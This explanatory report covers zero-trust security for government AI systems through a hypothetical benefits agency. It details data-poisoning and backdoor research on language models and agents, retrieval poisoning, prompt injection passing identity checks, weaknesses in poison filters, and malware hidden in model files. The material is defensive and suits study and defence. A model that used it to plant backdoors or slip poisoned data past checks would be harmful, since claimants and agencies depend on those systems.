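# Zero-trust security and national monitoring for government AI systems

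## What zero trust, national operations centres and government AI systems are

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which every request for data or a service must pass a check on who or what is asking, on which device and in what circumstances. A request is not trusted just because it comes from inside the organisation's own network. Many governments run a national centre that monitors their departments for attacks or coordinates the response to them.

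Zero trust and national operations centres both predate governments' use of language models on personal and secret data. The behaviour of a model that summarises medical files or drafts a benefits decision depends on its weights (numbers learned from data) and on the text it receives. An attacker who alters the data, the weights or the text can change what the system does without changing its code, and may be able to use it to reach records the attacker could not open directly.

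A hypothetical benefits agency holds records on 2 million claimants and employs 5,000 caseworkers, each of whom sends its AI assistant 20 requests a day, or 100,000 in all. These figures are invented to give a sense of scale. The assistant runs on an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, and the agency has fine-tuned it (trained it further) on past cases. For each request, the assistant fetches case files and policy documents for the model to use in its answer, a technique known as retrieval. The assistant is also an agent, an AI system that acts through software tools, and it can draft letters to claimants and update their records. At this volume, a fault in one answer out of 10,000 would affect ten cases a day, and reading every answer for one minute would occupy more than 200 people full time.

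### The perimeter and what replaced it

Organisations used to defend their networks at the edge. A firewall separated the internal network from the internet, and staff who logged in once could reach a broad collection of machines and files. The weakness of this approach, according to Rose, Borchert and colleagues in *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), is that an attacker who gets past the boundary can move freely from one machine to the next. They count this lateral movement among the biggest challenges for US federal agencies.

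The network's edge was also disappearing as staff took laptops home and used their own phones for work, and as agencies moved data to rented cloud servers. Much of what needed protection was therefore already outside the firewall. Early versions of Trusted Internet Connections, a US programme that made agencies consolidate and monitor their external connections, were based on the assumption that anything behind the gateway could be trusted.

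Doubts about that assumption are older than the term zero trust. The US Defense Information Systems Agency had worked on a "black core" design, which moved security from the perimeter to individual transactions, and in 2004 an industry group, the Jericho Forum, publicised the case against relying on a single static defence around a large network. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, later coined the name. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) turned the idea into a government reference when it published SP 800-207, by Rose and colleagues. The NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) still builds on it and sums up the attitude in two slogans, "never trust, always verify" and "assume breach".

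In NIST's definition, zero trust is a set of ideas meant to "minimize uncertainty in enforcing accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the defender regards as already compromised. Least privilege means giving each person, program or agent only the access its task needs. The wording is modest on purpose, since Rose and colleagues hold that nobody can eliminate the uncertainty. They then set out seven tenets:

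1. Every data source and every computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. All communication needs the same protection wherever it starts. A request from headquarters meets the same requirements as one from a café.
3. Access covers one resource for one session, and permission to open one database does not carry over to another.
4. A changing policy governs access. It takes in the identity of the requester, the application and the state of the device, and may add behaviour, time and place.
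5. The organisation monitors the condition of all its equipment and software, and may turn away a machine with known weaknesses.
6. Proof of identity and permission come before access, and the system keeps re-examining both while the session lasts.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its equipment, network and traffic, and uses it to improve its security.

Rose and colleagues present these tenets as ideals that an organisation may not fully meet, and they expect most to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter defences. They also limit the tenets to work inside an organisation or with its partners. The tenets do not cover anonymous members of the public, and they cover registered customers only in part, because an organisation cannot impose its internal rules on their devices. This is a large exception for the benefits agency. Its 5,000 caseworkers use agency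 laptops and come fully under the policy, but its 2 million claimants use their own phones, and the documents they upload go into the case files that the assistant reads.

### One request through the checks

Suppose a caseworker tries to open a claimant's file. A small program on the laptop intercepts the request and sends it to the policy decision point, which decides whether to allow it. Rose and colleagues divide this component into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out. The engine looks up the caseworker's identity and rights, and checks the laptop against the agency's inventory for an outdated operating system or unapproved software. It applies rules set by the case database's owners, such as requiring a second login factor, and takes in activity logs and warnings about current attacks. A procedure called the trust algorithm weighs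 all this information. Some versions also compare the request with past behaviour, and may refuse a caseworker who normally opens 30 files a day and suddenly requests 3,000.

If the engine approves the request, it logs the decision. The administrator then issues a credential for the session and configures the policy enforcement point, the component in the request's path that carries out the decision. In this example, it is a gateway directly in front of the database. The administrator sends these commands on a separate channel from the case data. The gateway then opens an encrypted connection to the laptop, and the file appears on the screen. The connection ends when the caseworker finishes, the session times out or the engine withdraws its approval.

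Nothing is checked again once it has passed the gateway. Rose and colleagues compare the area beyond the gateway to an airport's departure area, where everyone has passed the security checkpoint and is treated as trusted. They call such an area an implicit trust zone, and much of zero-trust design involves shrinking it by moving the gateway closer to what it protects.

When a caseworker asks the AI assistant to summarise a claim, that request leads to several others. The assistant searches the document store, reads the claimant's record and may call the tool that writes letters. Zero trust covers these requests too, because the requester in NIST's scheme can be a program as well as a person. The assistant can carry a workload identity, a short-lived and cryptographically checkable identity issued to a running program, and the gateway can limit the assistant to its own list of permitted actions.

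These measures limit damage more reliably than they prevent it. Rose and colleagues concede that a thief with the login and laptop of a human-resources employee can still open the employee database, because the account is meant to have that access, but the thief gets no further. Attackers can also target the system that checks requests. Anyone who can edit the engine's rules can approve whatever access they like, and if the decision point fails, the whole organisation can come to a halt.

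### Operations centres, CERTs and national centres

Following the seventh tenet produces a great deal of data, which analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) review. *How to Setup Up CSIRT and SOC* (Taurins, 2020), a guide from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, defines a SOC by its core service, which is detecting incidents by observing technical events in networks and systems. Analysts typically sit in front of a video wall that summarises the current situation, and they judge their work by the speed and breadth of detection and the rate of false alarms. One example in the guide is the operations room of the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which serves state and local governments in the United States.

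A computer emergency response team (CERT), such as CERT Polska in Poland, handles incidents once someone has found them, and warns others. In a large organisation, the SOC takes every alert and passes the serious ones to the CERT; in a small one, the same people may do both jobs. CERTs emerged after the Internet Worm of 1988, one of the first incidents to spread widely across the internet, and in 1990 they formed an international forum, FIRST, to coordinate their work. CERT is the oldest name and a trademark of Carnegie Mellon University, so many documents use the generic "CSIRT" (computer security incident response team) instead. A team is national if it has a formal mandate to carry out a national responsibility, according to TNO's *Getting started with a national CSIRT* (2021), and an independent body outside government can hold that mandate.

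National centres vary more. Britain launched its Government Cyber Coordination Centre, GC3, in 2023 as a joint effort of the Government Digital Service, the National Cyber Security Centre and the security teams of central departments. Government Security Group's *Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3)* says the centre coordinates the response to threats, weaknesses and incidents that are critical or involve more than one department. The UK Government's *Government Cyber Action Plan* says the centre exists to provide a single response for the whole of government. The plan also describes ransomware attacks on local councils that left social care workers unable to reach information about vulnerable people.

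Coordination of this kind falls short of a full national operations centre, a SOC that monitors systems across a government or country. The United States had something closer to this in 2020, when a programme called EINSTEIN sent data from sensors at the perimeter of federal networks to a national centre at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Rose and colleagues pointed out that the programme would have to change as agencies moved their protections closer to the data. The problem is greater with an AI assistant, because a sensor at the edge of the benefits agency's network could detect that the assistant was active but would reveal little about which documents it had read or which records it had altered.

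The names of these bodies are a poor guide to what they do. In the *Non-Paper regarding the Cyber Solidarity Act* (2023), 21 European response teams objected to the term "national SOC" in a draft EU law, because national CERTs could already do the monitoring and sharing it proposed. They advised legislators to specify functions rather than labels. The benefits agency likewise needs to know who receives the assistant's logs, who handles an incident and who warns other departments that run the same model.

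### From training data to a served answer

The machine-learning pipeline is the series of steps from collecting data, through training and testing, to running a model. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that different organisations often carry out different steps in generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. A developer trains a general model on material from many internet sources, and others download it, adapt it and build applications around it. The benefits agency controls only the later steps.

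| Stage | What happens for the benefits agency | What people usually take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | An outside developer trains the base model on text from many sources | Nobody planted text in those sources |
| Download | The agency copies the weights from a public repository | The file is the one the developer released, with nothing hidden in it |
| Fine-tuning | Engineers train the model further on past cases | The case files are genuine |
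| Testing | Staff compare its answers with known outcomes | Good behaviour in tests carries over to live use |
| Deployment | A server loads the weights and the supporting software | The model now running is the one staff tested |
| Retrieval | A search tool adds case files and policy documents to each request | Documents in the agency's own store are harmless |
| Answer | The model reads instructions and documents together and writes a reply | The model obeys the agency and treats the documents only as information |
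| Action | The agent sends a draft or changes a record | An action by an authorised program is one that a caseworker wanted |

Each entry in the right-hand column is an implicit trust zone, which zero trust was designed to shrink. A file in the agency's own document store is trusted without verification, as a laptop on the office network once was. A weights file that passed a signature check last month may stay in use without anyone checking it again.

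*Zero Trust for AI Systems* (2026) notes that NIST's 2020 reference does not mention model files, the provenance of training data (the record of where the data came from and what people did to it) or attacks on a model in use. The paper proposes an enforcement point for each of four layers: data, the model supply chain, the pipeline and inference (running the model). At the data layer, for instance, a gate would admit a document only from an authenticated source and store its hash, a digital fingerprint that exposes any later change. At the supply-chain layer, the registry of approved models would refuse a file without a valid signature. The paper supports the design with a worked scenario, which can show that the parts fit together but not how many real attacks they would stop.

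### What an attacker changes or takes

Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, classify attacks on AI by the type of system, the stage of the pipeline, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. For generative systems they distinguish four goals. An attack on availability keeps others from using the system, for example by making an assistant so slow that caseworkers give up on it. An attack on integrity makes the system produce what the attacker wants, such as a favourable reading of a weak claim. A privacy attack extracts restricted information, either claimants' details or facts about the model itself. Misuse means getting round the owner's limits on the system's output.

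An attacker can pursue these goals through four kinds of access. Training-data control is the ability to insert or modify some of the examples the model learns from. Model control is the ability to change the model's weights. Resource control is the ability to alter documents or web pages the model will read while in use. Query access is the ability to send the model requests. For predictive systems, such as one that scores claims for fraud, the NIST scheme adds control of the source code and of the data the finished model judges. The table applies the scheme to the benefits agency.

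| What the attacker changes or takes | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changes training data | Training-data control | Data poisoning: the fine-tuned model learns something false, or acquires a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only with a chosen trigger |
| Changes the model file | Model control, for instance as a supplier | The agency downloads and runs a model that someone has already tampered with |
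| Changes the input | Query access | A user talks the assistant out of its restrictions |
| Changes stored documents | Resource control | The assistant follows text planted in a case file |
| Takes stored data | Query access or resource control | The assistant reveals records that it has retrieved or memorised |
| Takes the weights | Query access for an imitation; access to the server for a copy | The attacker can study the model at leisure and prepare other attacks |

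Copying a model's weights from a server is ordinary theft, and Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platform to conventional security classifications. Imitating a model through queries is specific to AI. Guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with partner agencies from ten other countries gives the example of a competitor that sends an insurer's quotation model enough requests to build a working replica.

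The access column matters more than the names of the attacks, because some kinds of access are hard to get and others are available to anyone who uses the service. Changing the weights on the agency's server requires a break-in or a corrupt insider, but a person can get resource control over their own case file just by claiming benefits. If the agency later fine-tunes on closed cases, the documents a claimant uploaded become training data, which gives the claimant a little training-data control as well. Backdoors normally require access twice, once during training to plant the behaviour and once during use to present the trigger. A person who can file a claim this year and another next year has a small measure of both kinds of access.

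An attacker can also learn about the system easily. NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows, from white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, to black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little more than its replies. Because the agency started from an open-weight model, an outsider can download the same base model and experiment on it in private. The fine-tuned version stays secret, so the attacker's knowledge falls between the two extremes. That may be enough for an attack to work, since Vassilev and colleagues report that some inputs crafted against one model also work on others.

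Nobody has formally proved that widely used machine-learning algorithms are secure under stated conditions, as has been done for parts of modern cryptography. Vassilev and colleagues describe most defences as empirical, meaning that people adopt them because they seem to work, and a new attack technique may defeat them.

### When the requester is a misled model

Zero trust clearly helps against some of these threats. To poison the agency's training store or copy its model's weights, an attacker generally has to reach a repository or a server, and strong login checks and least privilege make that harder. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends both to help reduce data poisoning and model theft. In prompt injection, a language model follows instructions in text that it was meant to read as data. The directorate's list of measures mentions this attack only under logging, because frequent,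 repetitive prompts can be a sign of an automated attempt.

That difference follows from how the checks work. Suppose a claimant's uploaded letter has misled the assistant into trying to change the bank details on a record. The caseworker who opened the case and the laptop they used are both genuine. The assistant presents a valid workload identity, runs on an approved server and has permission to update records. The request therefore passes all the policy engine's checks. The problem is the reason for the request, which the engine's standard inputs don't record.

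Rose and colleagues warned of a version of this in 2020, when they wrote that an attacker who could interact with a software agent might trick it into doing something the attacker had no right to do. They meant programs that administer the security system itself, and they treated the danger as theoretical. The benefits assistant exposes the same weakness to 2 million people. Vassilev and colleagues suggest treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application so that a bad output can do little harm. This is close to zero trust in spirit, but it involves limiting what an approved requester may do as well as checking who it is. How far does zero trust help when an authorised model has been misled?

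## Keeping poisoned data out of training and retrieval

An attacker can corrupt an authorised model's outputs by tampering with its training records or the documents it retrieves. Checking who sends each request does not prevent this, because the data has already been altered. The benefits agency therefore has to screen the base model, the past cases used for fine-tuning and the documents that staff and claimants add every day before the system uses them.

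### How poisoned examples change a model

During training, software has a language model predict the next word in a text, then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next word slightly more likely. This process doesn't check whether the text is true or who wrote it, so planted examples change the weights just as genuine ones do. The effect of the planted examples depends on what they have in common.

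If poisoned training examples are simply wrong, the model gets worse overall. An attacker who wanted to spoil a fraud-scoring tool could label honest past claims as fraudulent and fraudulent ones as honest. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists this label flipping as the form of poisoning that lowers overall performance. The attacker needs many bad examples because each one is outweighed by many good ones.

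Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this general damage by training pairs of language models that differed only in a share ε of corrupted text. They then scored both on clean text, using perplexity, a measure that rises as predictions get worse. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

C and a are constants they fitted to the results. They proved that a would equal 2 if the training objective changed smoothly with ε around a well-behaved optimum. Halving the corrupted share would then cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents they found were not whole numbers and varied with model size and training time. Whatever the exponent, this kind of damage depends on the share of bad text, so adding clean data reduces it.

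A backdoor avoids most of that dilution. Every planted example pairs the same trigger, such as an odd phrase, with the behaviour the attacker wants. Genuine examples don't contain the trigger, so they do little to correct that behaviour. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) demonstrates this on a small model that learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some training examples, a short phrase comes first and the model's answer agrees with the user's mistake. A model with a working backdoor then accepts wrong suggestions almost every time the phrase appears, but still gets about 88% of ordinary questions right. In the benefits agency, the trigger might be unusual wording in a claimant's letter, and the behaviour a favourable summary of the claim.

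An attacker can also plant a false fact by repeating one claim in many wordings in the training data until the model gives it a higher probability than the truth. This needs no trigger, so anyone who asks about the subject may get the false answer, such as the wrong savings limit for a benefit. Genuine text on the same subject reduces this effect.

### How many documents an attacker needs

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that outsiders could cheaply tamper with the training data of large models. Some big datasets are lists of web addresses rather than copies of the pages, so an attacker can buy an expired domain and choose what later downloaders receive from it, which is called split-view poisoning. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that they put the cost of controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of images and captions, at about $60. Carlini and colleagues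 also described frontrunning, in which an attacker edits Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot so that the false text is saved in the published copy before volunteers can remove it. They estimated that up to 6.5% of Wikipedia was vulnerable to this.

These were calculations of what an attacker could buy or edit, not attacks on a released model. Six agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, including the NSA and the Australian Signals Directorate, issued joint guidance in May 2025. Their guidance, *AI Data Security* (2025), still calls both methods viable threats that need no particular sophistication.

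Attackers could get access to training data cheaply, but how much text they would have to plant was still unclear. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker would have to plant more documents to reach the same percentage, and larger models therefore seemed somewhat harder to poison.

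*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens, or pieces of words, per parameter, and also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document contained ordinary prose, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. If the attack worked, the trained model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

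The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 is enough for the output to break down visibly. The table compares this result with the older assumption, using the average length of a poisoned document, 1,680 tokens.

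| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Documents needed to fill 0.1% | 250 documents as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

One person can write 250 web pages, but writing 155,000 would take an organised campaign. If the number of poisoned pages an attack needs stays constant, doubling the training text does not make the attack harder, and it gives the attacker more places to plant those pages.

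This also weakens the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners' suggestion to add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples so that the model forgets them. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. More clean data helps against general degradation, but it is a poor defence against a backdoor. Clean training after the poisoning did somewhat better in a separate test, where it slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model from English to German.

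The experiment's largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones, its trigger was a fixed string, and its main backdoor only made models produce nonsense. The team also didn't put the poisoned models through realistic post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

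### What the 2026 experiments add

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both post-training and harmful actions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was an instruction to download and run a program from the attacker's address. Many of the poisoned documents stated this as a rule in ordinary prose, as if it were normal practice, so there was no odd formatting for a filter to detect.

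The backdoor survived, and its most effective trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which the victim's own computer would supply without the attacker's help. With this trigger, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. A rare string that the attacker had to plant in text the agent would read was much less effective, at 10.5% for the largest model. Without a trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and their scores on ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor.

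These results do not show that the figure of 250 applies to agents. A share of 0.1% here means 100 million tokens, about 240 times the volume that Souly and colleagues needed. When Hu and colleagues cut the share to 0.0005%, or roughly 500,000 tokens, the attack still sometimes succeeded against the largest model, but perhaps too rarely to be of much use to an attacker. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment also cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their percentage. The attack grew stronger with each increase in model size, which is evidence against the idea that size protects a model.

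*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely an attacker's website comment is to end up in a model's training data. The researchers found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of web pages. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted into copies of those pages, and the filters that developers use to select training text passed 5.5% of what remained. Together, these rates give a comment aimed at a random page about a 0.13% chance of entering the training data. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which the researchers consider feasible with automated posting.

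They then trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival. When 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6, and larger models generally kept less of the bias than smaller ones. On the evidence of these small models, a planted opinion is a smaller risk than a planted trigger for an agency that starts from a well-trained assistant.

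Training text can also pass on a preference for a subject it never mentions. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one model to admire a subject, such as the United Kingdom, while it wrote short answers to general questions. They removed every answer that seemed to refer to the subject and fine-tuned other models on the rest, and most of those models picked up the preference. The effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than the count, with 2,000 in a set of 5,000 working as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. The method therefore suits a dishonest supplier who provides much of a training set, but a claimant who controls a handful of case files could not use it.

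### Poisoning the documents an assistant looks up

Poisoning retrieval is more direct than poisoning training data because the attacker only has to change what the model reads when someone asks a question, not its weights. A search tool compares the question with the documents in the store and passes the closest few to the model. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) explains that, to succeed, a planted passage must both rank among the top results and lead the model to the attacker's answer.

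Zou and colleagues met both conditions in an attack called PoisonedRAG. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) reports that the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted passages per question, and later attacks needed only one. A large document store may give little protection, because a planted passage competes mainly with the documents that closely match its question. The evidence is mixed, since one small reproduction found that the attack succeeded less often as the store grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand.

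*ToxicRAG* (2026) describes attacks in which a single document presents the true answer as outdated and the false one as current. This method would suit an attack on a benefits agency, because the rules change often and a forged notice of a new savings limit would look like the real ones.

Poisoned training data and poisoned documents need different repairs. A bad training record has no effect until the next training run, which builds its effect into the model's weights. Deleting the record afterwards does not undo this, so the agency would have to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version. A bad document can affect answers as soon as it enters the search index, but only for questions that retrieve it, and it continues to do so across queries and sessions until someone deletes it.

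The agency can also limit how many cases one document can affect. If the search for a claim covers only that claimant's file and the policy library, a false letter can affect only the case it belongs to. The policy library is a more valuable target because one forged page there could distort thousands of decisions. Very few people need to be able to edit it. Planted documents may also carry prompt injections, which need separate defences.

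### The controls, from source to finished model

The agency must first decide which sources to accept. It can take policy texts only from the department that issues them, and choose a base model whose developer will account for the training data. NSA and its partners advise caution about models without that assurance. A list of approved sources keeps out open-web material, such as pages on expired domains and comments by strangers. For uncurated web data, NSA and its partners suggest trusting an item only if many sites carry it, although automated commenting could put the same falsehood on all of them. The agency cannot exclude claimants as a source, because it is obliged to accept their documents.

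When data arrives, the agency should compare its hash with the one the publisher recorded. This defeats split-view poisoning, because the new owner of an expired domain cannot produce different content with the same hash. The agency then signs the dataset and checks the signature before each training run to detect any changes made to records in storage or in transit. If the check fails, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise aborting the run and auditing the whole database. Model files need the same checks and several more.

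A signature shows who supplied the data and that nobody has changed them since, but it cannot show that they are true. If a claimant uses a genuine digital identity to sign a false statement of income, the signature is still valid. According to supply-chain guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), checksums and signatures verify a file only against its source, so they cannot reveal changes made before publication. A signature reliably identifies the signer only while the signer keeps the private key secret.

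NSA and its partners recommend recording the provenance of data in a signed ledger where people can add entries but not remove them. For the benefits agency, each entry would give the account that supplied a record, the date, any later changes and the training runs that used it. The ledger stops an insider from rewriting a record's history unnoticed. It does not block false documents, but once investigators find one, they can trace every model trained on it and everything else the same account supplied.

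Whoever adds data should not also be able to approve it. An engineer may propose 5,000 closed cases for fine-tuning, but a second person has to release them. A new page in the policy library needs the same approval. This stops a single corrupt employee, or a thief with one stolen login, from poisoning the data. The rule should apply to programs too, because the assistant can update claimants' records, and without a separate approver its own mistakes could become its training data. The rule fails if the two people collude, or if the approver has too many items to read before releasing them.

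Anomaly filters look for records that differ from the rest. They are useful against crude attacks, including gibberish, duplicates and clumsy label flipping, but have performed poorly in tests against careful ones. In a test reported in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), several filters were run on a dataset with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones, and most configurations found none. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 data-level defences, including a filter given a full description of the attack and a model that paraphrased every example. None reliably removed the poison. One explanation, from *RAGSentinel* (2026), is that some filters examine only the surface of a text, which the attacker controls.

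Published scores for retrieval filters can also mislead. PoisonedRAG's code puts the exact target question at the start of each planted passage, which makes the passages easy to recognise. When Kumar and Sahaym removed that opening and changed nothing else, 93% of the passages still reached the search results, and the share that one published filter missed rose from 19% to 76%. Of the 21 evaluations of such defences they surveyed, 12 did not report a false-alarm rate at the setting the defence would use. In their own tests, the same filter wrongly rejected about 10% of genuine documents. At that rate, if each of the agency's 100,000 daily requests fetches five documents, the filter would withhold about 50,000 genuine documents a day.

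Holding back new data is simpler, and it works against attackers who depend on timing, though not against those who can wait out the delay. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise sites such as Wikipedia to freeze edits until reviewers have seen them, or to take snapshots in random order, so that an attacker who times a false edit to a snapshot has to keep it in place for longer. The agency could fine-tune only on cases that closed at least six months ago, by which time appeals and fraud inquiries would have exposed some of the bad ones. It cannot delay a letter that a caseworker needs today, so the hold should cover training data and the policy library but not a claimant's own file.

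The last control is to test the finished model for triggers. Ordinary accuracy tests won't find a backdoor, as Hu and colleagues showed with the agents they trained, and testers who see only the model's answers have to guess the trigger phrase. They can try unusual phrases from recently added records and compare the new model's answers with the previous version's. Other methods inspect the weights or search for inputs that set off odd behaviour. Draganov and colleagues found that audits of finished models sometimes detected their attack, but did worse when it was hidden behind a password. These tests can find some backdoors, but a clean result doesn't show that there are none.

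Adding more defences does not always help. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) examined 35 published machine-learning defences and got 11 of them working together in a common test system. Some weakened others, and the results depended on the stage at which the researchers applied each one and on the order. The agency therefore has to test the combination it will run.

### An audit of 1,000 records

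Suppose someone has planted 250 bad records among the agency's 2 million case files. That is one in 8,000. An auditor who draws 1,000 files at random should expect to find 0.125 of a bad record, and the chance of drawing none at all is

(1 − 250/2,000,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.88

The audit would probably find nothing, because it has only about a 12% chance of including even one bad file. If the auditor recognises only half of the bad files, the chance of finding one drops to about 6%. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the agency would have to check about 24,000 files, which would take 4,000 hours at ten minutes each.

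Provenance records make the search far more efficient. If all 250 poisoned files arrived through one upload channel in a month when it received 20,000 files, a sample of 1,000 from that group would contain about 12 of them, and the chance of missing every one would be negligible. The agency should therefore focus most of its auditing on new sources, recent changes and accounts that supply unusually many records, and keep a small random sample to catch poisoned data elsewhere.

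Training on fewer files also reduces the risk. If engineers choose 50,000 of the 2 million files at random for fine-tuning, they will pick up about six of the 250 bad ones. That is a large reduction for an attack that depends on the number of poisoned files, and it has no drawback if 50,000 files are enough to teach the task. The protection disappears if the attacker can predict which files the engineers will choose, for example because they select the longest or most recent. Staying below 250 bad files also doesn't guarantee safety, because that figure comes from training models from scratch. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to give chosen words a negative meaning during fine-tuning.

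### Have a quarter of organisations suffered data poisoning?

The Australian Signals Directorate reported in its supply-chain guidance of 16 October 2025 that around 25% of organisations had been victims of AI data poisoning. It attributed the figure to "other research from 2025" without naming it. The figure probably comes from a survey for IO, a company that sells compliance software and was formerly called ISMS.online. IO (2025) announced in a press release on 17 September that one in four organisations had fallen victim.

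*The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025) includes a survey by the polling firm Censuswide of 3,001 people who work in information security, 2,000 in Britain and 1,001 in the United States. When asked what types of incident their business had experienced in the past 12 months, 26% answered "AI data poisoning".

That figure is self-reported, and there are good reasons to doubt that it measures poisoning. Only 19% in the same survey reported ransomware, which is much easier to notice because the attacker demands money. Poisoning is designed to go unnoticed, and researchers who planted it themselves struggled to build filters that could find it, yet 86% of respondents felt prepared to detect, resist and recover from it. Only organisations that train a model or supply it with documents can be attacked this way, so the rate among them would have to be even higher. Some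 respondents may have counted bad data, a chatbot's errors or a failed attempt. In the same survey, 71% said their organisation had been fined over data protection in the past year, which also looks too high.

The directorate's guidance also cites the joint publication of May 2025 as confirmation that attackers are already poisoning training data. That publication's passages on web-scale data are based on work by Carlini and colleagues, which showed that such attacks were practical and cheap but did not document one by a criminal or a hostile state. The 25% figure is best read as a sign that security staff worry about poisoning. To measure how often it happens, investigators would have to examine the data and confirm that someone had tampered with it.

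## Checking model files and the software that loads them

A bad base model can harm the benefits agency even if the agency screens its own case files. The agency downloads the model as a folder of files that strangers may have altered, and a large program called an inference server loads the files and answers requests. An attacker can hide a malicious program among the files, plant a backdoor in the weights, or exploit a flaw in the server. A file scan may catch the malicious program, but it cannot show whether the weights or the server are safe.

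### Formats that run code and formats that store numbers

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, and a file that held only numbers could not run anything. But many models come as pickle files, Python's own format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and Python carries them out when it loads the file. An instruction can call any function on the machine, including one that starts another program. An attacker can therefore put code in the file that runs during loading, before the model is used, with the same access as the loading program.

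Safetensors is a weights-only format. Each file has a header that lists the size and position of every block of numbers, called a tensor, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader copies the numbers into memory and executes nothing. It also rejects the file unless the listed tensors exactly fill the space after the header, so nobody can attach a program at the end (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). The Australian Signals Directorate recommends non-executable formats wherever possible and says they rarely have significant downsides.

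GGUF, a common format for running models on local machines, also stores numbers, but it has more places for an attacker to hide malicious content. Programs that load GGUF files read only the parts listed in the header and ignore anything after the last tensor, so an attacker can append a program there. The appended program stays inactive until something extracts it. A GGUF file also contains a chat template, a short script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. A hostile template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window.

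| Format | What happens on loading | What an attacker can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Python carries out instructions in the file | The loading step, the chat template and the weights |
| GGUF | The program reads the listed numbers and the metadata | Space after the last tensor, the chat template and the weights |
| Safetensors | The program reads the listed numbers and rejects leftover bytes | A separate chat template, scripts in the same folder and the weights |

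Safetensors models also have chat templates, usually in a separate file, so the format solves only part of the problem. Attackers can also hide malware in the weights. Düzgün cites EvilModel, a 2021 experiment in which researchers hid a malicious program in the low bits of the weights, where small changes barely affect the model. Another program would have to reassemble the malware before it could run.

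### Malicious models on Hugging Face

The website Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million public model repositories, and an attacker can publish one under a convincing name. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI release. The repository copied the original description almost word for word but added instructions to run a script. The script appeared to load a model, then fetched a command from a public web page and installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows machines. Because the command was on another site, the attacker could change the malware without editing the repository.

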